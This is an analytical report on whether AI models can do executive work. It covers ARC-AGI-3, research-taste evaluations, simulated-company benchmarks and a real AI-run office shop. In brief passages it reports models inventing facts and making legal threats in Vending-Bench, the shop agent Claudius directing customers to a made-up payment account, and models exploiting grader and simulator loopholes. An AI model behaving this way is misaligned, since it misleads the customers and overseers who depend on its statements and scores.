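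To test reasoning rather than knowledge, the designers built the games only on ideas that nearly everyone shares, such as that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public tried each game without training, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

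The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the AI needed:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the AI's number of actions and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. If people needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level has five times the weight of the first, so an AI that completes only the first four can score at most 67%, however few actions it takes. A total of 63% could come from an AI that finishes every level with 26% more actions than people need, or from one that plays efficiently but fails the hardest levels.

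When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game at a human pace would have scored 6.7%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

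Squaring makes the rise look steeper. An AI that needs five times as many actions as a person scores 4% on a level, and one that needs 20% more actions scores 69%. The scores also can't be used to test for exponential growth, because they are percentages. But in eight months the leading models went from failing almost every level to completing most of them at close to a human pace.

### The software around the model

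The same model can get very different scores depending on its harness, which METR calls a scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness also controls what the model remembers between requests.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model keeps the notes it writes but loses its private reasoning between moves. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% under these conditions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI objected that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical set-up. ARC Prize replied that common conditions make comparisons between companies fair.

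ARC Prize now publishes a second score, from a harness that uses the memory features each developer built for its model. Private reasoning carries over from move to move, and the software condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in this harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% in an adapted set-up. Most of the gap between the standard and second scores seems to come from memory. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected. With its reasoning preserved, it scored above 96% at every setting.

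A harness can also contain human solutions. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working on three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a fourth public game but left it at zero on a fifth. Preserving a model's own reasoning gives it no strategy for any particular game, so Astra's 99.9% is harder to dismiss.

The higher score is the relevant one for an employer, because a firm would use the best set-up it could buy. But a successful human attempt at one of these games typically takes about eight minutes, and keeping track of a problem for that long is much easier than remembering why a department lost its funding nine months ago.

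### Learning the rules

Astra's records look like those of a real investigation. ARC Prize found that it kept notes on positions, rules and planned moves in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. In a separate experiment, where it could also run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and for the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

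With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could complete the games. But Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Practice on similar games might explain some of the improvement. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two previous versions of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 used the number code for colours from those puzzles in its reasoning, although the testers' prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The designers responded by making the private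 games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. That makes it harder to practise for the private games, but only the developers know what their models practised on.

Even with that doubt, Armour and Eidenmüller's claim that AI needs many similar past cases no longer seems to hold for problems like these. Astra worked out the rules of the private games with no past cases from any of them. So the rarity of a problem is, by itself, a weaker obstacle to executive work than it was in 2020.

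However, the games leave out most of what makes a rare business decision hard. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, the same action has the same effect each time, and a level ends as soon as the player wins. The controls can include an undo key, whereas an executive who closes a factory cannot undo the decision after a rival hires its engineers.

### Why training favours checkable work

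A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check quickly. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because it needs a score for every attempt. Scoring must use little enough computing power to be repeated millions of times, finish quickly enough to be used during training, and be accurate enough that good work gets high scores.

When good attempts are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can approve mostly bad ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and ten are good. If the problem is to write a program and there is a complete set of tests, only those ten pass. If the problem is to devise a business strategy and the judge is right 90% of the time, the judge approves nine of the ten good strategies but also 99 of the 990 bad ones. More than nine in ten of the approved strategies are then bad, and the model learns to produce whatever persuaded the judge.

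*ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for automating a field with current reasoning models: the underlying model must know the field well, and the field must give exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Executive work may partly meet the first condition, because text about business is plentiful, but it doesn't provide exact feedback.

The pattern of recent gains fits this account. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, and those three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models without outside tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This is weak confirmation, because the data include only about a year from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model has unmatched "judgment" in professional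 work, but two of its headline results, on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, come from tests with definite right answers or win conditions.

### Ways to train judgement

Developers could replace the automatic check with a grader, either a person or another model, that scores answers against written criteria. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, so a grader need not be a brilliant strategist. People are too slow and expensive to score millions of attempts, so models would do most of the grading. They would have to be very accurate. In the example above, even a grader that was right 99% of the time would approve about one bad strategy for every good one.

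A simulated firm would give a model faster feedback than a real one can. A computer could work out the consequences of a decision in minutes, so the model could try a thousand mergers. But it would learn what succeeds under the designers' rules, even where those rules misrepresent real firms. The simulation must also score each outcome, so someone must still decide how much profit would justify breaking a promise to the staff.

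Judgement might also improve without being rewarded directly, through transfer from checkable work. A model that learns to prove theorems and repair software practises comparing options, noticing errors and abandoning plans that don't work, all of which executives need to do. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for transfer if its developers did not train it on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3*, written before Astra, argued that the reasoning of the models of the time, unlike that of people, depended on their knowledge of the field and on training for the task. Astra's results count against the strongest version of that claim, since the games require no specialist knowledge. The results don't show transfer to problems where the model gets no signal that it has succeeded.

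### METR's judgement tasks

METR tested this more directly in November 2026, when it added open-ended tasks related to AI research to its evaluations. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

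Designing an evaluation requires a good deal of judgement. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat, and predict whether the result would change anyone's mind. A model that writes flawless code could still lack this judgement and build an evaluation that nobody needs.

The result is still a crude measure of how far the models are from producing useful designs. If a design counts only when someone finds it useful, a near miss counts the same as a hopeless attempt, and a modest improvement could take a later model from no useful designs to several. METR's staff also know which evaluations they already have and what they plan to study next, so a capable outside researcher might struggle to impress them too. The fairest comparison would be with the share of outside researchers' designs that the same staff found useful without knowing who wrote them.

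The philosophy task also matters for training. A philosophical argument has no answer key, so the standard has to come from people's judgement. If models are worse than people at telling strong arguments from weak ones, they will be unreliable graders for other models.

Anthropic built a test of a similar skill, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE). Claude Opus 4.6 generated proposals for AI safety research, and researchers in that field rated them. A model taking the test has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. Guessing would be right half the time. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, and models did worse.

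In the comments on *TASTE*, a forum post about the benchmark, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed and adjusted their ratings, while the models had no chance to. The reader also asked whether the researchers agreed better than chance only after these discussions, and a reply confirmed both points. The discussions make the comparison less fair to the models. The lack of agreement beforehand is also a problem for anyone who wants to train judgement with graders, because experts' separate first opinions are not a usable standard if they agree no better than chance.

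Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, and none of these results implies that their judgement has stopped improving. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Newsroom America also quotes, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and said that a fuller understanding would need much more research.

### Better than the experts at choosing experiments

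*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published six weeks before METR's results, reached a much more favourable result. It measured one part of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting the results, using eight new, open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model gets no credit for being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

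Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best human attempt at each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with less than half as much experimental computation, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The efficiency margin is uncertain because there were only eight problems, but the whole interval is above one.

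The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ this much because research has diminishing returns. When more computing adds little to a score, a slightly better model can be much more efficient. Suppose an expert scores 50 points after 20 hours of computing and 55 after 40 hours. A model that scores 55 after 20 hours is twice as efficient as the expert, although its score is only 10% higher than the expert's at 20 hours.

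Efficiency matters to a laboratory that is short of chips, but the final scores are a better guide to how quickly the quality of the research is improving. They give less support to the idea that judgement has recently begun to improve as fast as programming ability.

### Choosing the mountain and choosing the route

*TastyBench*, a forum post on measuring research taste, distinguishes strategic taste, "picking what mountain to climb", from tactical taste, choosing how to climb it. This distinction helps reconcile TasteVal with METR's findings.

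In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn set the problem and measure success numerically. Each experiment returns a measurement, so if Opus 5.5 picks a poor experiment, it can see the result and do better next time. METR's models had to decide for themselves what was worth evaluating, and their success depended on whether experienced researchers wanted the result. A model can therefore beat experts at finding an efficient way to reach a given goal and still choose goals badly.

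It's hard to know whether the models lack strategic taste or only lacked feedback, because METR's task differs from TasteVal in both respects. To find out, METR's staff could comment on each design and let the model revise it several times, as a supervisor would with a new researcher. If the designs became useful, a firm could get good strategic advice from a similar model as long as experienced managers kept correcting it. If the designs still weren't useful, more feedback of that kind would help little.

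### From research to running a firm

The table compares three of these tests with the six features of executive work.

| Feature of executive work | ARC-AGI-3 | TasteVal | METR's evaluation design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, strategic decisions | Rare but not strategic | Partly | Yes |
| Late and noisy feedback | No | No | Partly |
| Unwritten or concealed facts | Hidden rules only | No | Partly |
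| Changing environment and rivals | No | No | No |
| Conflicting interests | No | No | No |
| Personal responsibility | No | No | No |

Research judgement is most like executive judgement when a laboratory chooses a new direction. Such choices are rare, past ones are a limited guide, and it may take a long time to see whether they were right. The two are least alike where other people are involved. An executive may have to rely on a department head who has a motive to hide results because she fears for her budget, a problem that experiments don't pose. The eight problems in TasteVal also don't include a competitor who sees the model's plan and changes his own, or two colleagues who both have a reasonable claim to the same money.

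Failure on METR's task is therefore more informative about executives than success on TasteVal. Designing an evaluation involves no hostile rivals or negotiations, and a model that does it badly would have to handle both if it ran a firm. But far more people have written about business strategy than about evaluating AI, so models may know more about what makes a good pricing plan than a good evaluation. METR's researchers are also demanding judges, while an AI executive would only have to match human executives, who make many bad decisions.

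TasteVal's result should carry over best to similar management problems, where someone has already set the goal and numerical feedback arrives within days. One example is a retailer choosing which of 20 prices to test next week. The retailer's decision about whether to be in that market at all is closer to the question that METR's models answered badly.

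## Experiments in which AI runs a simulated company

An executive has to decide both which market to be in and what to charge next week, and then deal with the consequences. Some AI-run shops serve real customers, but few owners would hand over a real company as an experiment, so researchers build software that imitates one. They can restart a simulated company from the same point, and no one is harmed if it goes bankrupt. These experiments are the most direct evidence on the carry-over premise, because they give something close to an executive's job to the models whose scores in mathematics and programming have risen so fast.

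### From vending machines to start-ups

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced the forerunner of these experiments, Vending-Bench, in 2025. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for months, finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. Each step is easy, but *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the early models fell into loops of failure from which they rarely recovered. Some invented facts, and some made legal threats.

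Newer models do much better. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over five 365-day runs of Vending-Bench 2. Once it had found good suppliers and products, its balance grew steadily. But the test is easier than running a firm in one important way, because an agent that sets a bad price sees sales fall the next day. The test also has a loophole, because the language model that plays the suppliers sometimes rewards promises that no real supplier would believe.

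He and colleagues published YC-Bench in April 2026 to test how agents handle consequences that take longer to appear. An agent runs a start-up for one simulated year with $200,000 and a fixed staff. It picks contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and pays wages that rise with every completed contract. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts their contract, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet, and missing it costs 35% of the advertised fee. These clients offer good money, so the agent can recognise them only from its own record of failures. The software deletes all but the last 20 turns of the conversation, so an agent that doesn't write down a client's name is likely to make the same mistake again.

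Of the 12 models, only three reliably finished with more money than they started with: Claude Opus 4.6 ($1.27 million on average), GLM-5 ($1.21 million) and GPT-5.4 (just over $1 million). Two others made a profit on average, and seven lost money. Half of the models took on dishonest clients more often than if they had chosen contracts at random. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never noted down a client to avoid. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early on, and the trust they built up cut the work on later contracts by as much as half.

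### A software company with hidden customers

CEO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues at Princeton University released in June 2026 and later revised, requires the agent to make far more decisions with far less certainty. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the cash it holds at the end, and the run stops if the balance falls below zero.

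The agent can take any number of actions each simulated week, using 34 tools. It can set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, pay for product development and computing capacity, negotiate with corporate clients, and post on a simulated social network. It does all this by writing programs, and it can search 19 tables of company records.

The customers follow fixed rules with some randomness. They belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a hidden limit on price and a hidden standard of quality, and the standard rises with the price:

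required quality = q_min + (q_max − q_min) · ψ(price ÷ price limit)

Here q_min and q_max are the lowest and highest quality the customer would ever require, and ψ is a function that rises as the price approaches the customer's limit. Customers subscribe if the quality they experience is at least the quality they require. Quality is a single number that is raised by spending on development and lowered by overloaded servers, unanswered complaints, tight usage limits and advertisements inside the product.

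The market also keeps changing. Rival firms sometimes launch better products, which raises the quality that every customer requires. Rivals can copy 20% to 50% of the accumulated gain from improvements to NovaMind's whole product, but they copy improvements aimed at one customer group more slowly. Customers' tastes drift, and the agent learns about booms and slumps only from delayed reports.

### One price change, followed to its end

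Suppose NovaMind sells a plan for $25 a month and the agent raises the price to $30. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are those of the simulator. One customer would pay at most $40 and has a q_min of 20 and a q_max of 60. If ψ is 0.4 at the old price and 0.6 at the new one, the customer requires a quality of 36 at $25 and 44 at $30. They experience a quality of 40, so the plan was good enough at the old price but isn't at the new one.

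The company's cash doesn't change that day. The simulator records satisfaction as a moving average, so it falls gradually. If each new day counts for a tenth of the average, this customer's satisfaction turns negative after about a week. From then on they are more likely to need support and to complain in public, and they lower the company's reputation a little every day.

The customer does not decide whether to stay until the next bill arrives, up to 30 days after the price change. They move to another plan if one meets their standard, and otherwise they cancel. Cancelling further damages the company's reputation, and some of that damage spreads to related customer groups. Each dollar of advertising then brings in fewer prospects, and fewer customers remain to recommend the product.

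The benefit of the price rise arrives sooner than the harm. Suppose 1,000 customers pay $25 a month, and each month 10% leave and 100 join. Revenue is steady at $25,000 a month. After the price rises to $30, 15% leave each month and only 90 join. Revenue jumps to $28,200 in the first month and stays above $25,000 for three months. It drops below the old level in the fourth month, and by the end of the seventh the losses exceed the earlier gains. In the long run, revenue settles at $18,000 a month.

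An agent that judged the price increase after two months might well raise the price again. One that waited until the fifth month would see falling revenue but couldn't be sure of the cause, because a rival's launch, an unreliable server or a slump would also drive customers away. To find out, it could check whether customers on plans with unchanged prices are leaving too, or give one group a discount and see whether more of them stay.

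### Results from sixteen models

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 models always finished with less than the $1 million they started with. Qwen 3.7 Max finished its best run with $365,000, eight models finished with between $33,000 and $75,000, and four went bankrupt every time. A program that followed fixed rules and used no AI finished with $15.8 million.

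Twenty-five of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, including some by the most successful models. The models' average survival times imply that Fable 5 went bankrupt once, on day 385, and Opus 4.8 once, on day 134. Sol went bankrupt twice, both times around day 190. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through one run, but it never finished a full 500 days with more than $33,000.

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version to see whether the length of the test was the problem. No model finished above its starting cash, and they concluded that most models are weak at co-ordinating decisions even towards a near goal. That may be too harsh, because customers pay every 30 days, so hardly any could pay more than twice in 50 days. Even Fable 5's best long run was down to $626,000 on day 30 before its cash grew twentyfold. However, GPT-5.5 did make a profit over 50 days in an earlier version of the benchmark,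 according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*.

Rivals seem to account for more of the difficulty. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the company, it generally had more cash if its rivals were weaker, and removing them made the task much easier. The model could therefore handle the routine work of running NovaMind but struggled when customers kept expecting more. This supports the earlier suspicion that success in a fixed market is weak evidence of success against rivals who respond.

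### What the better runs did differently

The successful models were better at finding out what the simulator hid from them, such as which of several advertising channels works best for each customer group. A model that guessed would put 20% of its budget into the right channel. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in a smaller share than that, while Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in a larger one. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their own cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than the other three.

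Some of their analysis was sophisticated. On day 231, Opus 4.8 wrote a program that sorted subscribers by join date and plan. In the week it examined, all 10,613 of the newer customers on the first plan had cancelled when their bills came due, while 97% of the long-standing customers on the second plan had renewed. Opus 4.8 used these rates to forecast the next week's income.

The better models also aimed their spending at particular customers. Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into improvements for specific groups, which rivals are slow to copy, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. The better models also wrote more contingency plans, although Chen and colleagues measured this by counting the word "if" in the agents' notes, which is a weak method. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to setbacks by spending less and waiting. Its company survived all 500 days in two of three runs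 with this approach but never made any money.

These findings describe the winners but don't prove why they won, since most of the comparisons are between two of the best models and a few of the worst. The winners also succeeded in different ways. Fable 5 kept a fairly small customer base until the final week and was still changing its plans late in the run. Opus 4.8 attracted many more customers early on but had none left by the middle of the run. Sol grew fastest, then wound the business down and had no customers left by day 420.

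A real owner would not want those last two results. A company with $11.3 million in the bank and no customers has no future, but the CEO-Bench score doesn't count anything after day 500, so running the business down can be the right strategy. Even Fable 5 planned for the end, assuming in its forecast for the last five weeks that it would cut weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $7,000.

### How far the scores can be trusted

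All three runs of each model used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events. With the same seed, for instance, market research always uncovers new customer groups in the same order. The runs therefore show how much a model's behaviour varies in one market, but not how it would perform in another. Three runs are also too few to estimate a bankruptcy rate precisely. If a model goes bankrupt in one of the three, the 95% confidence interval for its true bankruptcy rate is 1% to 91%.

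Reporting the best run favours models that take big risks. A model that makes a large profit a third of the time and goes bankrupt otherwise has a 70% chance of making a large profit at least once in three runs. An investor with only one company to entrust to the model would care more about the results of the other two runs.

The program that beat every model had unfair advantages. It served one customer group, spent $6,000 a day improving the product for that group, and never changed its prices. Chen and colleagues chose this strategy by trying 24 versions on the same seed as the models, so the program in effect had 24 attempts at the same market. They also told it which advertising channel worked best, which the models had to discover. Its $15.8 million result shows that a simple strategy could make good money in this market, but not that a simple program would beat AI in a company it hadn't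 been tuned for.

Chen and colleagues also estimate, very roughly, that a perfect player could finish with about $2.2 billion. Even Fable 5 finished with less than 1% of that. But the estimate assumes that NovaMind starts all ten research projects on the first day, when they would cost $9.2 million together and the company has only $1 million. A better player could surely finish with more than $15.8 million, but nobody has shown how much more.

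The software used to run the model also affects how well it performs. Chen and colleagues wrote software that clears the conversation each week and leaves the agent only the notes it has saved. Fable 5 and Sol both took fewer actions per day and did worse when run instead in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the instructions built into those tools suit programmers rather than managers. Software designed for running a company might well raise the scores.

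Revisions of the benchmark changed the results even more. In the version that The Decoder described, Fable 5's best run ended with $47.2 million, Opus 4.8's with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5's with $21.3 million. The current figures for the same models are $12.6 million, $2.4 million and $33,000. One of Fable 5's earlier runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two, some requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. A trend based on scores from different versions would be misleading.

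The most serious omission is a human score for comparison. Chen and colleagues write that the agent faces the same challenges as a human chief executive, but they do not report having one run the simulated company. The models would be far behind if experienced founders typically finished with $100 million, but Fable 5 would be a very good manager if most founders went bankrupt by day 200.

### Eight AI companies in one market

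In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), AI models run companies that compete with each other, rather than with rivals simulated by equations as in CEO-Bench. Eight companies start with the same stock and $500,000 each, and compete for the same customers for 500 simulated days. Every seven days, the model running each company decides on prices, orders, marketing, research and capacity, and can bid for large contracts. It sees its own company's records but not its rivals'.

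Customers are limited, to about 690 chances of a sale each day, so one firm's success comes partly at the expense of the others. If each firm sold one product to one kind of customer, firm i's share of those chances would be

e^(v_i) / (e^(v_0) + e^(v_1) + … + e^(v_8))

where v_i is how attractive the firm's offer is and v_0 is the attraction of buying nothing. When all nine options are equally attractive, each firm makes about 77 sales a day. If one firm doubles its e^v by cutting its price, it sells 138 and each rival drops to 69. The rivals can then cut their own prices, which no rival in CEO-Bench can do.

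Yan and colleagues used eight models and a fixed-rule program that they had selected in a separate search. Each market left out one of these nine players, and they ran every combination on three seeds, which gave 27 markets in total and 24 results for each player. The score is the firm's final cash and stock minus what it started with.

| Player | Average gain or loss | Bankruptcy rate |
|---|---|---|
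| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0% |
| Fixed-rule program | −$47,000 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 13% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 38% |

Astra's gain is a return of about 23% on its starting assets over 500 days, or 16% a year. Two-thirds of all results were losses. When Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the seeds, Astra and Sol stayed profitable on average, but Qwen's small profit sometimes became a loss. This experiment is a better test than CEO-Bench of whether the strongest models can beat a simple program, because the program here had no private information about the market. Two of the models clearly beat it, though Yan and colleagues chose the program using markets with nine firms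 instead of eight, so it may not have been at its best.

They also measured each model's effect on its competitors by rerunning the market with the fixed-rule program in the model's place. The other seven firms together did $350,000 better when Astra ran the eighth firm than when the program did, and $221,000 worse when Sol ran it. The agents' notes and accounts suggest this was because Astra kept trimming surplus stock and unused capacity, while Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity to win customers from the others.

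A model's result can therefore depend on which competitors it faces. Claude Sonnet 5 spent more on development when Sol was present, and lost more. But the firms could not talk to each other, borrow money or hire anyone, so the experiment did not test whether the agents could negotiate an alliance or keep a good employee from leaving. No people took part in this experiment either.

### Four officers who want the same money

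In most of these simulations, no one inside the company disagrees with the chief executive. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around such disagreements. It is also called CEO-Bench, but neither it nor a third CEO Bench, from the AI company Turing, is related to the Princeton benchmark.

The model has to move money between a company's business units over several rounds, with advice from four officers in charge of finance, technology, operations and marketing. For example, the finance officer may know that credit is tightening, while the marketing officer knows that an opportunity will soon close. The advice conflicts, and the model must produce a plan and explain how it weighed the arguments. Many cases have several acceptable answers, so a fixed program scores each plan on whether it addresses the officers' different views, suits the company's condition,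 takes account of earlier decisions and stays within the financial limits.

Five models attempted 13 cases, once each. They scored highest on obeying the limits (79 to 93 out of 100) and lowest on choosing how boldly to act (58 to 70). Common mistakes were siding with one officer, acting too cautiously when the situation was unclear and forgetting earlier rounds. Dai and colleagues also see a trade-off between engaging with conflicting advice and acting decisively. The average scores do not show it, since the two models that scored highest for considering the officers' views also scored highest for boldness, but it could still appear within individual cases.

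These results provide almost no information about the best current models, because all five models tested were small or old, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The set-up is also easier than a real dispute. A single model plays all four officers and the chief executive in one pass, so no officer can hide or exaggerate anything.

A model could score well by learning Dai and colleagues' opinions about strategy. To mark a plan as too timid, they had to decide how bold it should have been. They drew on research which found that companies that moved more of their investment between units created more value. That finding is a reasonable guide to companies in general, but it can't show that a particular company should close a particular unit.

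### What fixed rules leave out

The table compares the five simulations on the six features of executive work.

| Feature | Vending-Bench | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench (Princeton) | CEO Arena | *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, strategic decisions | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Late and noisy feedback | Barely | Late, not noisy | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Unwritten or concealed facts | Partly | Dishonest clients | Hidden preferences | Rivals' records | No |
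| Changing environment and rivals | Barely | No | Yes, rivals follow rules | Yes, rivals are AI | Changes, no rivals |
| Conflicting interests | No | No | No | No | Yes, but one model plays everyone |
| Personal responsibility | No | No | No | No | No |

These experiments cover late feedback and hidden facts much better than the research tests do, but they hardly cover conflicts between people. NovaMind has virtually no employees, and the agent improves the product just by spending money.

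Fixed rules in a simulation can make a model look better than it is. In CEO-Bench, for example, a corporate client has a secret maximum price and makes counter-offers that move towards it by a formula. A client with a maximum of $100 might offer $60 and then halve the gap each time, offering $80 and then $90. An agent can work out the pattern from old negotiations, and its only risk is that the client stops replying after too many rounds. Real buyers may bluff, change their minds or talk to a competitor during the negotiation.

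Practice on the simulator could also raise a model's score without improving its judgement about any other company. For example, the model could learn to let all its customers go before day 500. YC-Bench is open to anyone, and Chen and colleagues have published the complete records of their runs, so later models' training data may include them.

Other simplifications make models look worse. NovaMind cannot raise money, so it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero for even a day, whereas a real start-up with rapidly growing sales would probably find an investor or get a bank loan. Some of the 25 bankruptcies in CEO-Bench might have been temporary shortages of cash. A model with a brilliant idea for a new product gains nothing from it, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to score such ideas. A model's wide knowledge of real industries also helps less in a market with invented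 rules, though a human manager would have the same disadvantage.

Nobody yet knows which kind of error is larger. To find out, researchers would need to have the same models, or the same people, run both a simulated company and a real one, and check whether those who did well in one did well in the other. Yan and colleagues note that they have not tested whether their results transfer to real firms.

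### Successive models

If rapid gains on benchmarks carry over to executive work, each new model should run a company better than the one before. CEO-Bench includes five pairs of successive models, all tested on the same version of the benchmark.

| Older and newer model | Best final cash | Average days survived | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | $33,000, $11.3 million | 401, 294 | 2, 2 |
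| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 | $71,000, $2.4 million | 414, 378 | 1, 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 | $38,000, $64,000 | 419, 471 | 1, 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash | Bankrupt, $75,000 | 137, 500 | 3, 0 |
| GLM 5.1, 5.2 | Bankrupt, $54,000 | 156, 377 | 3, 2 |

The newer model's best run beat the older model's in all five pairs, which would happen by luck only about once in 32 times. So newer models seem to be better at running the company, and the only three models that made money are recent. But in the two pairs with the largest gains, the newer model was no safer to put in charge, since it went bankrupt just as often as the older one and survived for less time on average.

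Profits pay for further growth, so small differences in skill compound over a run, and the rise from $33,000 to $11.3 million does not mean that ability grew 340-fold. A company that grows by 20% a month is 18 times larger after 16 months, while one that grows by 25% is 36 times larger. Lewis made a similar objection to measuring ability in hours. With only two data points per developer, researchers also can't tell exponential growth from linear growth. To do that, they would need to run models from several years on one fixed version of the simulation, with many seeds, and count something like the share of runs that end in profit.

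A model's performance in one simulation is also a poor predictor of its performance in another. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 were the three models that did well in YC-Bench. Their immediate successors, Opus 4.7, GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.5, all lost money in CEO-Bench. Nobody has run both generations on both tests, but these results are hard to reconcile with a single ability to run companies that improves with every release. More likely, each simulation requires a different mix of skills, and CEO-Bench is harder.

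Chen and colleagues' results stop with models from the summer of 2026, so the newest comparison comes from CEO Arena, where GPT-6 Astra competed with its predecessor Sol. Astra had scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning unfamiliar games, but it earned only $18,500 more on average in the simulated market. Sol earned $132,000 more than the fixed-rule program did in the same seat, while Astra earned $116,000 more. The improvement at learning games therefore had at most a small effect on profit. The limited number of customers may have left little room for a better manager to earn more, and the agents could think only a limited amount each week.

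## AI in real organisations and the limits on its authority

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who designed the simulated vending machine, also run Andon Labs, a company that puts AI models in charge of real shops. The shops are small, but their customers can flatter the AI manager, gang up on it and forge documents, which was not possible in the simulated companies.

### Shops with an AI manager

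In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

Over about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It stocked up on metal cubes, which had become an office joke, and sold them below cost. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of the discount but brought it back within days. It also told customers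 to pay into an account it had made up. A competent shop assistant would have avoided these mistakes, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. It used newer models (Sonnet 4 and then 4.5), better tools and more machines, including ones in New York and London. Loss-making weeks had mostly stopped. The models, tools and rules all changed at about the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedure, because Claudius now had to check a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price.

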